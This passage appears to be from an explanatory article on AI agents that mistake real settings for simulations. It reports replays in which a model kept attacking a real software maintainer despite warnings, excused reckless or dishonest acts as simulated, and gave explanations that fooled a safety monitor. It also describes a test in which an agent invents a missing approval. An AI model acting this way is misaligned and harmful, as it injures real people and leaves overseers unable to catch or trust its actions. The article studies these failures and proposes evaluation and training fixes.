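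Järviniemi and colleagues found Mythos 5 harder to stop when they replayed their institute's own incident with simulated tools. The model continued from a summary of earlier work, to which they added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

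The position of the warning may explain part of the difference. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three more steps had followed. The clarifications in the summary were also followed by more and more steps as the run went on.

It is unclear whether Mythos 5 really believed that it was in a simulation. Readings of its activations suggested unspoken doubt in 19% of the steps where it called the environment simulated, but Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive. The model's explanations also misled a program that Anthropic uses to look for dangerous behaviour. The program flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the incident when it was shown the model's reasoning, compared with about 50% when it was not.

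### Whether better simulations could make this error more common

There is a simple reason to expect that they could. Suppose an agent weighs some piece of evidence $e$, such as a payment page that works properly:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid e)}{P(\text{test}\mid e)} = \frac{P(e\mid \text{real})}{P(e\mid \text{test})}\times\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{test})}$$

Suppose an agent expects nine simulated workplaces for every real one, so it starts with odds of 1 to 9 that its workplace is real. Suppose also that every real workplace has a working payment page, but only 1% of simulated ones do. Seeing a working payment page then raises the odds to 100 to 9, a 92% probability that the workplace is real. If simulations improve until half of them have such a page, seeing one raises the odds only to 2 to 9, or 18%. An agent that reasons correctly would then judge a real payment page to be probably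 simulated.

This calculation describes an ideal reasoner, and there is little evidence that actual models behave this way. Anthropic suspects that training in so many simulations inclines its models to assume they are in one whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite a report from OpenAI that in 0.76% of real internal traffic, a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation.

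In about 1% of its answers about the maintainer, Mythos 5 made the error the calculation predicts and presented agreement between independent sources as a sign of a high-quality simulation. In 90% of answers, the model pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. Many real programmers keep such a file, so this mistake had little to do with how convincing simulations have become.

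Two other findings count against a steady worsening. The excuses became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, and newer models do better in simulated reruns of the incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 such runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But in all the harmful runs, the models had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, so these rates don't measure how often the models would mistake a real system for a fake one. Testing the conjecture would require comparing models trained in crude simulations with models trained in convincing ones, and none of these experiments did that.

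Even without settling this question, developers can make the error less dangerous by training agents to respect limits when they think nothing is real. Anthropic now uses more training tasks that cannot be completed within the rules, and rewards the model for stopping. In an experiment, a version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of such alignment training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

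Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. A test should also give the agent an acceptable way to stop. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run and gave the model permission to end a broken task, it ended the task every time within four steps of losing its original target. On the synthetic complaints desk, the evaluator could include a refund that needs approval from a team leader who never replies, and a button that passes the case to a person. An agent that makes up the approval fails the test, even if it worked out that the team leader doesn't exist.
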